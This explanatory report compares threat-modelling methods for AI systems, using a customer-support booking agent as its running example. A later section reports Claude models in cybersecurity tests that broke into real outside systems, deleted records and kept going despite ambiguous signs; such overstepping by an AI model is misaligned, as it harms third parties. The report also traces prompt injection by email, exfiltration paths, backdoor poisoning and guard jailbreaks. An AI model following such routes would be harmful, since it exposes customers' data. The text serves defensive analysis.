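The types are general so that teams can reuse an analysis across products, and each team fills in the components for its own system. The paper's examples of validation criteria are little help because they repeat its examples of inputs word for word, apparently by mistake.

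### Nine capabilities over an asset

Security engineers usually record whether a weakness threatens an asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues find this too coarse for AI, so they split confidentiality and integrity into four capabilities each and leave availability undivided. A capability here is something an attacker can do to a particular asset, not the attacker's level of skill.

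| Property | Capability | What the attacker can do | What it also implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Inspect | Read the whole asset | Partially inspect, indirectly inspect |
| | Partially inspect | Read some of it | Indirectly inspect |
| | Indirectly inspect | Infer its properties from how the system uses it | Nothing further |
| | Monitor | See whether and how often the system uses it | Nothing further |
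| Integrity | Make arbitrary changes | Change any part of it | Inspect, make limited changes, everything those two imply, and withhold (by deleting) |
| | Make limited changes | Change some of it, or change it under constraints | Partially inspect, indirectly inspect, influence, contribute |
| | Influence | Change it indirectly, usually through a related asset | Indirectly inspect |
| | Contribute | Add data without reading the rest | Influence and indirectly inspect, for the attacker's own data only |
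| Availability | Withhold | Prevent others from using it | Nothing further |

Some of the implications are deliberately pessimistic. The table treats the ability to make arbitrary changes as implying full inspection, although a person who can overwrite a file cannot always read it. The Intel researchers would rather have a team explicitly rule out a capability than forget to consider it.

An attacker can also use a weak capability to gain a strong one. In model fingerprinting, the attacker measures how long a model takes to respond, which is indirect inspection. If the timings correlate with the model's design, the attacker can deduce the design and has in effect inspected it. Code that always takes the same time removes the correlation, so the attacker can still measure response times but can't deduce the design from them.

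### How a capability weakens and spreads

Most assets consist of components, and a capability over one component usually gives an attacker a weaker capability over the whole. *Threat Modeling for AI* gives the example of a dataset with two sources. An attacker controls the first source but can make only limited changes there, because people inspect its data during labelling. The attacker has no access to the second source. The attacker can therefore contribute to the combined dataset, meaning they can add harmful examples without seeing the rest.

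An agent's input includes a short description of each tool, which often comes from the tool's supplier. A malicious supplier can write anything in that description. Once the software combines it with the user's question, the supplier can steer what the model does with the question without being able to see it.

Contributing is a weak capability in ordinary software. Any website with a review form lets strangers add data to a database they cannot read, and one review does not change how the site handles the others. But a sentence added to a language model's input can change what the model does with the rest of that input, and an added training example can change how the finished model treats other people's inputs. This is why the Intel researchers call the capability "uniquely prevalent, and devastating, for AI". Access control offers so little protection against it because many AI products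 are designed to accept text from strangers.

An attacker's capability over one asset also extends, usually in a weaker form, to the assets that depend on it. Someone who can change the training data at will can influence the model, and someone who can change an input at will can influence the output. Someone who can falsify validation results can influence the hyperparameters, because engineers adjust them in response to those results. When one model's output becomes another's input, an attacker who can influence the output can also influence that input. A team that supplies only a dataset can therefore state what an attacker could do to that dataset, and downstream teams can work out the effect on their own assets.

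The stage of development limits what an attacker can do to an asset. Software that validates a dataset needs to read it but not write to it, so an attacker who takes over that step cannot permanently change the data, but could still falsify the validation results. After deployment, the training dataset is normally kept separate from the running system, but the model has memorised parts of it, so an attacker can inspect the dataset indirectly by studying the model's answers.

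### Matching the map against known attacks

In the first of the method's two phases, the team lists each AI asset and the capabilities that an attacker could gain over it. Some of these come from vulnerabilities the team has found in its own system. Others are assumptions about parts it got from elsewhere, such as a pre-trained model. The team could assume that an attacker controls everything it didn't build, but Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues allow it to assume less control if it can support this with records of the part's origin, the producer's reputation, or the scrutiny that a popular model has already received. The developer of the booking assistant might reasonably assume that no customer can alter Claude's weights, but the same assumption would be much harder to defend for a model from an anonymous account on a public repository.

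In the second phase, the team compares this map with a knowledge base of attacks. Each entry lists the minimum capabilities that the attack needs, written, like the map, as pairs of an asset and a capability. An attack is in scope if, for every pair it needs, the map contains a pair with the same asset and either the same capability or one that implies it.

The worked example is a backdoor in an image classifier that blocks extremist advertisements. The attacker wants the classifier to pass any advertisement that carries a faint pattern. The attack has two requirements:

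1. Contribute to the training data, so that some harmless advertisements with the pattern teach the classifier to trust it.
2. Make limited changes to the inputs later, by adding the pattern to extremist advertisements.

The researchers describe four ways to meet the first requirement. An attacker could publish a doctored dataset, alter the data during collection or in storage, take over the software that modifies images just before training, or feed innocent-looking images into a pipeline that gathers new data. The first two require the ability to make limited changes to the data, and the third allows arbitrary changes. The last requires only the ability to contribute data, with no access to the victim's machines, so the knowledge base lists "contribute" as the minimum. An attacker who can make either kind of change can also contribute, so this one entry covers all four routes. The attack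 needs both requirements, so an attacker who has planted the backdoor but cannot afford advertising space will still fail.

A team can also block the attack somewhere other than its source. Retraining a model is expensive, so the researchers suggest that the team might instead check the model's answers against a second model or a source that doesn't use AI.

### The Enterprise RAG case study

Intel's main case study is Enterprise RAG, an open-source design for a system that answers questions using a company's documents, email, chats and technical databases. The software converts these into numerical representations called embeddings and stores them in a vector database. It then retrieves relevant passages from the database for each question. A gateway controls access to the services. Filters called LLM Guards check text before it goes into the prompt and again after the model answers.

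*Threat Modeling for AI* lists seven critical assets in this system: the enterprise data, the embedding model, the vector database, the language model, its fine-tuning dataset, user queries and generated responses. An attacker might read the embeddings in the vector database, overwrite them with malicious ones, or add new entries without altering the old ones. The analysis finds potential weaknesses in the gateway, the guards and the database's access controls.

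The researchers then work through a jailbreak, in which the attacker must craft a query, get past the guard, and receive the unfiltered answer. They judge the vector database and data sources to be well protected but think clever prompting might defeat the guard, so they recommend concentrating on the guard instead of adding security everywhere.

This is weak evidence for the method, because a security engineer could have guessed, without listing any assets, that prompting might defeat a prompt filter. The case study also departs from the method. Its capabilities are mostly plain "read" and "write", and one of them, "execute", is not among the nine. The jailbreak depends on the guard, which is not on the list of critical assets.

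The method's dependency rules lead to a more interesting attack that the case study doesn't trace. Company email is one of the data sources, and anyone can send the company an email. An outsider can therefore add to the retrieval dataset, which feeds into the model's input and so influences its output. This is the first half of EchoLeak, and a team could derive it from the rules without having heard of that attack. To find the second half, in which the data gets out through an image link, the team would also have to notice that an outsider can read part of the output.

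A shorter example in the same paper concerns an agent that writes and compiles Rust code. The agent adds one of the company's internal packages to a project without specifying the private registry it should come from. An attacker has published a malicious package under the same name in the public registry, and the build downloads that one. The attack needs capabilities over the project's code, the environment in which the agent runs commands, the model and the company's registry settings. Only the model fits readily into the eight types. The Intel researchers had to extend their list as soon as they turned to an agent.

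### The case against analysing one attack at a time

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues developed the asset-centric method because they object to going through a catalogue such as ATLAS one attack at a time. To decide whether an attack applies, a team has to look for each of its steps in every part of the system, including suppliers' parts that the team cannot see, and then repeat the process for the next attack. With 50 attacks and 10 parts, that could mean 500 comparisons. Under the asset-centric method, the team examines the 10 parts once, someone describes the 50 attacks once for all products, and a program matches them. When researchers publish another attack, nobody needs to re-examine the product.

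The method also divides the work sensibly between specialists. A hardware engineer may know that a certain fault lets an attacker briefly alter a model's weights while it runs, but not which AI attacks that would enable. The engineer only has to record the capability, and the knowledge base supplies the attacks.

The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because a team working through ATLAS can reuse its diagram and notes from one attack to the next. The promised saving also depends on the knowledge base, which the researchers were still building when they wrote. Their program does the matching, but they report no results from it, so it is unclear how many attacks it finds or how many of its findings are false alarms.

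The map can also miss attacks if the security analysis behind it is incomplete. If nobody has noticed that the email plugin passes invisible text to the model, the map will omit the corresponding capability, and the program won't match any attacks to it. The program also cannot match an attack that nobody has described. The Intel researchers themselves recommend using both approaches, and suggest that ATLAS could add capability requirements to its entries.

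### STRIDE-AI

In *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, Mauri and Damiani base STRIDE-AI, their asset-centred version of STRIDE, on failure mode and effects analysis. Engineers developed this technique for military and aerospace equipment. A team using STRIDE-AI first writes down what each asset is for, what it depends on, and how it could fail to do its job or do something unintended. The team then applies the STRIDE categories.

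The two researchers also redefine the security properties for machine learning. A model is "available" only if its outputs are useful and clearly distinguishable from random noise, so poisoning that ruins a model counts as denial of service even if the server stays up. Their definition of confidentiality for a training set is stricter than usual. It holds if someone observing the trained model learns no more about any record than they would if a random record replaced it.

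In one example, a renewable energy company predicts equipment failures at solar plants. Devices at the plants sign each measurement before sending it. The company later labels each measurement with its meaning and streams the labelled data to a separate platform for training. An attacker who wants to tamper with the training data could insert false measurements or switch the labels on real ones. The signatures prevent the first attack but not the second, because the company adds the labels after the devices have signed. A general entry for "tampering with training data" would have hidden that difference, and the team might have assumed that the signatures prevented both attacks.

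The ready-made tables are less reliable. They assign authenticity and integrity to labelled data but not confidentiality, although Mauri and Damiani's own definition of confidentiality concerns a training set. A team following the tables would not ask whether labelled records could leak when it examined labelled data, and would have to find the problem under "deployed models" instead. When Mauri and Damiani score three threats from the solar example with DREAD, they get averages of 4.0, 4.4 and 5.2, all medium risk. They accept that no team's first list will cover every way a machine-learning system might fail, and advise updating it continually.

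### ThreatFinderAI, an early test with users

Neither STRIDE-AI nor the Intel method comes with a test of whether other people can use it. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool, ThreatFinderAI, and a small experiment with it. The user first names a key asset and the property that matters most, such as the confidentiality of customer data. Although the method starts from an asset, it needs a diagram almost at once, so the user then draws the system with 72 symbols for AI assets taken from ENISA's work. The tool identifies the assets in the drawing and looks up threats to them in a graph built from the catalogues of ENISA, OWASP and ATLAS. The user decides which threats to keep, and the tool suggests countermeasures.

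The experiment used a real platform, then under development, for sharing and analysing health data. Four experts, two in conventional security, one in AI security and one in data science, made a threat model of the platform without the tool and found 44 threats. The tool's graph contained 96, including all 44.

Seven people who reported no knowledge of cybersecurity then watched a tutorial, learned about the platform and used the tool to make their own threat models. The four experts assessed the results and found that four of the seven had identified every relevant threat.

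| Participant's degree | AI knowledge | Usability score (out of 100) | Found every relevant threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data science | Practical | 55 | Yes |
| Data science | Practical | 70 | Yes |
| Software systems | Theoretical | 85 | Yes |
| Software systems | Theoretical | 52.5 | No |
| Information systems | Little or none | 52.5 | No |
| Pharmacy | Little or none | 75 | Yes |
| Law | Little or none | 45 | No |

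The pharmacist's success surprised the researchers because this participant had trouble identifying the assets. The usability scores average about 62, which von der Assen and colleagues call acceptable. But the scores range from 45 to 85 among only seven people, so it is hard to predict how the next user would fare.

The result is encouraging for a tool aimed at beginners, but the experiment could hardly have shown that the tool helps people think of threats, because the graph already contained every threat the experts had found. A participant whose drawing included the right assets could have found all the relevant threats by accepting every suggestion. More than half of the 96 entries were not on the experts' list, and the researchers concede that users still have to discard the less relevant ones. They do not report how many irrelevant threats each participant kept. The experts who judged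 the answers had also written the reference answers, and the experiment had no control group working from a printed catalogue or without help.

A second trial, at a legal advisory firm, shows how quickly choosing an asset narrows the analysis. The firm was considering a language model for drafting objection letters, and also used the tool to estimate its possible losses. The tool found ten assets in the drawing but displayed only four, because the firm had chosen data confidentiality as its goal. The firm picked customer information, for which the tool suggested six threats. Excluding threats from the development stage left three.

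That is a manageable number, but the narrowing overlooked a risk. The firm set aside the case files because they belonged to an outside supplier and so seemed less critical. Later in the same exercise, the files turned out to pose a legal risk, since the model might copy the supplier's copyrighted text into a letter. The firm had ranked the files by the harm their disclosure would cause, without considering the harm that using them might cause.

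### The booking assistant's assets

Van hamme and colleagues list seven assets for the booking assistant. The table sets them beside the eight Intel types.

| Asset | Example of harm | Closest Intel type |
|---|---|---|
| API credentials | Someone copies the keys | None |
| Messaging accounts | The agent sends unauthorised messages | Outputs |
| Workspace files | Source code or passwords leak | None |
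| Conversation history and memory | False notes affect later sessions | Inputs |
| The agent application | A changed setting weakens security | None |
| Customer database | Someone copies or corrupts records, or the booking site stops | Inputs, once query results reach the model |
| End users | Customers fall for a fraudulent message from the agent | None |

The last entry would be easy to overlook on a data flow diagram, where customers appear as outsiders who might attack. In the asset list, they are also people who might be harmed, because they trust messages from the developer's address.

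Four of the seven assets have no counterpart among the Intel types, partly because the Intel researchers expect a team to add their AI-specific types to an ordinary threat model. But a small business that rents its model and uses only the Intel list would miss much of what it stands to lose.

The Intel capabilities still help trace an attack from one asset to the next. For example, a customer might send a support email with hidden instructions.

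1. The customer can make arbitrary changes to the email, having written it.
2. The email is one component of the model's input. The customer cannot read the others, such as the developer's message and the notes from memory. Over the whole input, the customer can contribute.
3. The output depends on the input, so the customer can influence the output. The published rule for this step assumes arbitrary changes to the input, but successful prompt injections show that contributing is enough.
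4. The output includes tool calls. The customer can therefore influence which database query the agent runs in the shell, and the records come back to the model as part of its next input.
5. The agent answers the customer by email. If the answer contains other customers' records, the customer can now partially inspect the database.

If the agent saves a note in its memory based on the email, the customer also contributes to the input of later sessions.

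Capabilities weaken as they spread through the first three steps, as they are supposed to. At the fourth step the customer's capability increases sharply, because the shell command runs with the developer's database password. The customer began with the ability to add text to a prompt and ended up reading a database. This increase comes from the agent's permission to act for the developer, which is not in the table, and the Intel rules about components and dependencies do not predict it.

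### Authority, motive and order

Few lists treat an agent's authority as a separate asset. It is absent from the eight Intel types and from Karagjaur's fourteen assets. Suppose an email persuades the booking assistant to promise a customer a full refund. The developer now has to honour the promise or disown it, even though nobody has read a secret, altered a record or interrupted a service. Van hamme and colleagues cover part of this under unauthorised messages, but they have no entry for the wider question of what the agent may commit the business to.

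Some recent lists come closer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, includes the integrity of the agent's behaviour, meaning that the agent follows its intended goals and not an attacker's. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of agents, puts "human and organizational authority" first among its protected assets. This leads to a threat that a list of data and credentials would not suggest, which is that an agent gradually expands the permissions delegated to it. The proposed controls include permissions that expire quickly and that an agent can never strengthen when passing them on. At present the booking assistant may do everything without asking. If its developer listed authority as an asset, the obvious next step would be to write down which actions it may take on its own.

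An asset list also leaves out who would attack and why. The customer in the example can reach the database, but most customers only want their booking fixed. A competitor might want the whole customer list and a prankster might only want to crash the site, but the map of capabilities looks the same for both. Some methods therefore add attackers separately. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) follows its table of assets with four types of adversary and the assets each can reach. The Intel researchers also tell teams to record how capabilities differ between attackers, such as an insider and a remote attacker, but their published matching procedure does not use that information. It checks each requirement separately, so it could rate an attack as feasible when an insider meets only one requirement and a remote attacker meets only the other.

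The matching procedure also ignores when the attacker has access. A backdoor works only if the attacker reaches the training data before training and the inputs afterwards. An attacker who breaks into the dataset after training has to wait for a retraining that may never happen, but the procedure puts the attack in scope either way.

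## What does starting from the attacker reveal and miss?

Attacker-centric threat modelling starts with who would attack and why, which an asset list leaves out. The team describes the plausible attackers, works out what each could do to the system, and deals first with the attacks that a likely attacker could manage. The developer of the booking assistant would therefore consider a dishonest customer before a foreign intelligence service, although the latter could do far more damage.

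### Describing an attacker

A full attacker profile covers goal, knowledge, access, skill and resources. NIST's current taxonomy of attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), has terms for the first three and lists four goals for attacks on generative AI.

- In an availability breakdown, the attacker stops other people from using the system, for example by giving the model a pointless task that takes a long time.
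- In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system produce output that suits the attacker, such as a recommendation for a fraudulent product.
- In a privacy compromise, the attacker obtains restricted information. The term covers stolen model weights as well as customers' addresses, so it is closer to what security engineers call confidentiality.
- In misuse enablement, the attacker gets around limits that the owner has placed on the system, usually to obtain content that the owner forbids.

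An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know everything about the model and its training, to black-box, where they can do little more than send queries. Testers use white-box attacks to see how a system performs in the worst case. The booking assistant falls in between, because anyone can read OpenClaw's source code, but Claude's weights are secret and an outsider doesn't know how the developer has configured the assistant.

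The taxonomy describes four forms of access that an attacker may have to generative AI: control of some of the training data, control of the model's parameters, query access, and resource control, meaning control of documents and web pages that the model will later read. A customer of the booking platform has resource control because the agent reads customers' emails. The customer also sees the replies, which gives them limited query access and lets them try again after a failed attempt.

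Vassilev and colleagues also record whether an attack happens during training or after deployment, which the Intel matching procedure leaves out. But they do not grade the attacker's skill or budget. Van hamme and colleagues rate skill as low, moderate or high, and keep a threat source only if it has a believable motive and a way to get into the system. This leaves four sources for the booking assistant.

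| Threat source | Aim | Way in | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious customer | Other customers' records | Support email | Low |
| Competitor | Customer database or source code | Email, doctored web pages | Moderate |
| Opportunistic outsider | No fixed target | Web pages the agent reads | Low to moderate |
| Accident | None | The developer's ordinary requests | Not applicable |

They consider the malicious customer the most realistic of the three hostile sources, because the business invites customers to write in and the attack takes little more than a convincing message.

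The email plugin comes from OpenClaw's community and handles all the support mail, so whoever maintains it could read or alter that mail. Van hamme and colleagues chose their four attackers from a general NIST list that includes suppliers such as this maintainer, but they left suppliers out, perhaps because they saw no motive. A team that selects attackers by motive has to guess what strangers want, and a wrong guess leaves every attack those strangers could make out of the threat model.

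### Grading attackers by resources

A company that holds valuable model weights has to consider attackers ranging from hobbyists to governments. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research institute RAND sorts these attackers into five grades by "operational capacity" (OC), which is roughly what a team of a given size could achieve with a given amount of time and money.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Head start |
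|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2, professional opportunist | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3, crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for insiders, access instead |
| OC4, standard operation by a leading state | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover |
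| OC5, top-priority operation by a leading state | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Access built up over decades |

RAND interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. It scored each method's feasibility from 1 to 5 for each grade of attacker. Eight methods were probably infeasible for the lowest three grades but feasible for states. Profiling attackers this way lets a company that is worried only about criminals leave those eight for later.

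The scores are only rough central estimates of expert opinion, and the experts agreed much less about strong attackers than about weak ones. Each score also covers only a single operation against an average technology company with basic security. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 5% per attempt, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one break-in, so many amateurs can pose a greater risk than one professional.

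The developer can use RAND's grades but not its scores, because the booking assistant's customer doesn't fit the scale well. The customer may have an amateur's budget, but RAND's amateur starts with no access to the organisation, while the customer can write directly to the agent. RAND also left out prompt injection except where it leads to running code, because the report is about stolen weights.

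*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the framework to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. It lists 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to know-how, and keeps the five grades unchanged. Its experts rated several vectors as feasible even for OC1, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and social engineering (tricking people into giving access). These attacks require little skill because they exploit the defender's mistakes. An attacker's low grade is therefore a poor reason to rule out serious harm.

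The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* builds on the top of the scale, setting out requirements for data centres that could plausibly withstand OC5 operations. The contrast with a solo developer, who has no use for the standard, shows how far the choice of attacker determines the cost of the defence. At the two highest levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect isolated facilities, intensive staff vetting, and restrictions on travel and communication.

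### From the ATLAS catalogue to a particular system

A profile describes what an attacker can reach, and ATLAS adds what attackers have done with that kind of access. Its tactics are the attacker's aims at each stage, from reconnaissance to getting data out and causing damage, and its techniques are methods of achieving those aims. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* calls these the "why" and the "how". ATLAS case studies trace particular attacks through both tactics and techniques.

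The catalogue has grown quickly. In September 2025 it had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). By August 2026, EC-Council, a security training organisation, reported 16 tactics, 170 techniques and 57 case studies. The 170 probably includes sub-techniques, and if so, the comparable figure for September 2025 is 112. Much of the new material concerns agents. Vectra AI counts 14 agent-focused techniques in a late-2025 update and describes a further expansion in February 2026.

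MITRE has also started to record how strong the evidence for each technique is. The label "feasible", for instance, means someone has made the technique work in a research setting. A team can use these labels to distinguish attacks that criminals already carry out from those that have only worked in a laboratory.

To apply the catalogue, a team has to turn general techniques into attack vectors, which are concrete routes into its own system. Doing this for the malicious customer takes four steps.

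1. Drop the techniques that need access the customer lacks. A customer cannot alter Claude's training data, so poisoning it drops out. The developer should still note that this assumption depends on Anthropic's security.
2. Take each remaining technique and follow the customer's data through the data flow diagram to every place where the technique could work. Prompt injection gives at least two vectors, the text of a support email and an attachment. A doctored web page is a third, but it belongs to the outsider's profile.
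3. Note the controls that already apply to each vector, and whether the customer has the skill to get past them.
4. Check that the customer can complete every step the attack needs. If one step is impossible, record the reason, because a later change to the system may make it possible.

Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, recommends ATLAS as a shared vocabulary because it found that teams without one often overlook risks or treat them as a checkbox exercise. Using ATLAS can also become a checkbox exercise, since a team may tick off "prompt injection" after examining the email text and never check the attachments.

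Even the name of a technique can leave the attack route unclear. Vassilev and colleagues call an injection direct if it comes from the system's main user and indirect if a third party plants it, so an injection in a customer's email would be indirect. But Van hamme and colleagues count email among the channels for direct injection, because outsiders can write to the agent. A team can avoid this disagreement by recording the route itself.

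### An attack tree for the malicious customer

Unlike a list of steps, an attack tree shows which steps are alternatives. The attacker's goal goes at the top, and each branch breaks it into smaller steps. The steps under an AND node must all succeed, while under an OR node any one is enough. Van hamme and colleagues take the idea from an article that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier published in 1999.

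Their tree for this attack has two branches under an AND node: the customer must manipulate the model, and the records must leave the system. The version below simplifies the details but adds a separate branch for reading the records.

```
GOAL: a customer obtains other customers' records
 |
AND
 |-- 1. The agent follows the customer's instructions
 |      OR
 |      |-- a. they are in the text of a support email
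 |      `-- b. they are in an attachment
 |
 |-- 2. The agent reads other customers' records
 |
 `-- 3. The records reach the customer
        OR
        |-- a. the agent sends them by email
        |-- b. a shell command sends them to an outside server
        |-- c. a Telegram reply includes an image address that
        |      carries them, and the app loads the image
        `-- d. a Telegram reply includes a link that carries
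               them, and the developer clicks on it
```

An attacker needs one option from branch 1, the single step in branch 2 and one option from branch 3, which gives 2 × 1 × 4 = 8 complete paths. A defender can defeat the whole attack by blocking any one branch of the AND node, but blocking an OR node means blocking every option under it.

In its strictest setting, the sandbox cuts shell commands off from the network, which blocks option 3b but leaves six of the eight paths open. Email and Telegram messages still get out because the messaging tool runs outside the sandbox. Van hamme and colleagues therefore add a list of approved email recipients and a filter that removes suspicious web addresses from the agent's replies.

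The list of recipients is a weak defence against this attacker, who is a customer. The list has to include customers for the agent to do customer support, so the agent could still send the records to this one. The list would stop the agent from writing to a stranger's address, so it helps more against an outsider than against the attacker they chose it for.

Branch 2 is a better place to intervene. Suppose the agent handles each support email using a database account that can return only the sender's own records. All eight paths then fail, as would any path that uses a way out nobody has thought of. The developer would have to confirm the sender's identity with something more reliable than an email address, which is easy to fake. The agent would also need a separate account for tasks that cover all customers, such as checking the latest sign-ups, and it must not be able to switch to that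 account while answering an email.

The published tree has only two branches, so it does not show this option. It also does not show whether a shell without a network connection could reach the database. If it could not, the sandbox would block both the theft and the agent's legitimate lookups. Two competent analysts can therefore draw different trees for the same attack and recommend different controls. Some teams also assign likelihood scores to the nodes, and any omissions in the tree carry over into those scores.

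### Choke points and tests

A step that many attack paths share, such as branch 2, is a choke point. MITRE (2026) looked for choke points across several attacks on OpenClaw by matching the attacks to ATLAS techniques, drawing the order of the steps, and working out which techniques the attackers relied on. A control on one of those techniques protects against several known attacks, and perhaps against new ones that need the same step.

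A red team, a group that attacks a system with the owner's permission, can also use profiles and trees as a realistic brief. For the booking assistant, the testers would get a customer account and an email address, but no access to the developer's settings. They would work on a copy of the system filled with invented customers, and succeed if one customer received another's record. Each path in the tree is one test. Because the model's answers vary, the testers would have to repeat each test before they could conclude much from a failed attack.

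In May 2026, MITRE (2026) described work on automating such tests. The first scenarios include prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, and testers can rerun the same attack on a different model. That would help the booking assistant's developer, because a new version of Claude may respond differently to an email that the old one ignored. MITRE plans to release the code publicly and connect it to Caldera, its tool for imitating attackers.

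A red team that keeps strictly to the attacker profile will miss whatever the profile got wrong. White-box testing partly remedies this. If testers who can see all the settings still fail to obtain a record, the developer does not have to rely on customers being unaware of them.

### Does every new attack need a new analysis?

*Threat Modeling for AI*, a paper from Intel, argues against starting from a catalogue of attacks because a team must re-examine its product whenever someone adds an entry. An engineer who finds an ordinary software flaw also has no quick way to learn from ATLAS which attacks the flaw makes possible.

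The objection is serious for a large product with parts from many suppliers, because the team has 170 techniques to consider. It matters less for a team that has profiled its attackers first. The booking assistant's customer cannot access the training data or the model's parameters, so the team can rule out whole families of techniques for that attacker before looking at the diagram. Attack trees also let the team reuse earlier work. Van hamme and colleagues point out that when a new technique appears, the team can see at once which branches it affects. For example, a new way to hide instructions in an email would add an option to branch 1 without changing the rest of the tree.

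Defenders who use catalogues can also reply that known behaviour is the best available guide to priorities. Evidence that attackers repeatedly use a certain technique helps a developer decide what to fix first, which a complete list of everything an attacker could do to every asset does not. This is why MITRE's search for choke points starts from actual attacks on OpenClaw. RAND relied on similar evidence when it chose its 38 attack vectors, most of which people have already used in real attacks.

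RAND also explains why this reasoning fails for the strongest attackers. Most advanced state-run groups stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them, and many attacks are never made public. An estimate based only on detected attacks will therefore understate what these groups do. The bias is smaller for crude attacks, which victims tend to notice. Known behaviour is thus a good guide for a small business worried about dishonest customers, but a poor one for a company guarding model weights against governments.

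Agents are also new, so the record of attacks on them is short. If there are no case studies of corrupted agent memory in small businesses, for example, that may only be because few small businesses have run such agents for long. The team can use the catalogue to decide what to do first, but an attack isn't unlikely just because it is unlisted.

### When nobody is attacking

Some harm has no attacker, and an attacker profile helps little with such failures. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures outside adversarial use, such as plain inaccuracy, from their taxonomy. Van hamme and colleagues include accidents among their threat sources, and the agent's mistaken cancellation of paid bookings is one such accident.

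In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' real systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests made by the same outside partner. Each test gave the model a fictional scenario, a target machine and a secret to retrieve. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The instructions also did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack.

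- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, a public site from which programmers download Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into accounts that had nothing to do with the test, but stopped when it realised that they were real.
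- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abandon its task.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models mistook the real internet for part of the simulation. The September assessment withdraws much of that explanation, finding that the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and were willing to cause harm to finish a task. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by chance, because it continued in most of the replays.

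Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. The company was judging its own models, and it has given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to investigate.

The danger came from the model's skill and its internet connection. No hostile outsider was involved, and the testers meant no harm to the companies affected. A team that had listed the attackers with a credible motive for misusing the test environment would have had no reason to include the model. Even if it had, it would have recorded the model's goal as retrieving the secret, which is what the testers wanted.

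For an agent, then, it makes sense to fill in the profile's entries for access and skill and ignore motive. The developer of the booking assistant would record that the agent can reach the live database, the customers' inboxes and the open internet, and ask what a capable and persistent program could do with them if it misunderstood a request. An entry marked "accident" tends to bring to mind a single wrong command, but the runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work.

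Whether an incident has an attacker depends partly on whose threat model it is. For the companies that the models broke into, there was an intruder, and an ordinary profile of a skilled outsider would have covered much of what happened to them.

### Skill that comes from a model

The Mythos 5 incident is also relevant to how teams rate human attackers. One copy of the model registered an account, published harmful software, collected credentials and used them against a security company. A person with access to such a model would not need to know how to do any of this. The test models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products, and Anthropic found that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The skill available to an amateur therefore depends on which models they can use and how well the safeguards on those models work.

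There is good evidence that attackers use AI in real attacks. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure in October, along with new techniques that rely on AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, scams and surveillance. These reports are weaker evidence that AI helps beginners carry out attacks, because a skilled group that works faster with AI would leave similar traces.

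RAND's grades can accommodate the change if a team reads them carefully. Each grade compares an operation with what a team of a certain size could do, and the labels, such as "amateur", are only examples. One person who can do the work of ten professionals with AI tools belongs in OC3, whatever their training. A team would be wrong to assign grades by identity and assume that a customer must be an amateur.

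The customer's skill hardly matters for prompt injection by email, which was already easy, but it matters much more for routes that used to require an expert, such as finding an unknown flaw in the booking site's code. A developer who dismissed that route in 2024 because no customer could manage it should look at it again. Writing the assumption next to the rating, for example "low skill, with the public models of December 2026", helps later readers tell when the rating is out of date.

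## What does starting from scenarios reveal and miss?

Scenario-centric threat modelling starts from a story about what an attacker does, whereas an attacker profile records what they want and can reach. For example, the story might begin with a customer sending a particular email, which the agent reads, and the team then follows the consequences step by step. The team can begin without a complete diagram or asset list, and people who know the business but not its software can help write the story.

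### Misuse cases

Engineers often write use cases to work out what a new system must do. A use case is a sequence of actions that gives a user something of value, such as ordering goods from an online shop. *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases* (Sindre and Opdahl, 2001) describes the opposite, a misuse case, which is a sequence of actions that ends in a loss for the organisation or one of its stakeholders. Whoever initiates it is called a "mis-actor".

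The team writes the ordinary use cases first, because a system must have uses before it can be misused. It then adds the mis-actors, such as a thief or a competitor, and what each might do. Finally, it looks for links between the use cases and the misuse cases. In the paper's example, an attacker floods an online shop by repeatedly registering as a customer. This misuse case includes the ordinary use case of registration, which the shop needs and so cannot simply remove.

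A full misuse case also lists the conditions that must hold for the misuse to work, and the team can stop that misuse by making any one of them false. For instance, one way of stealing the shop operator's password works only if the operator can log in over the network.

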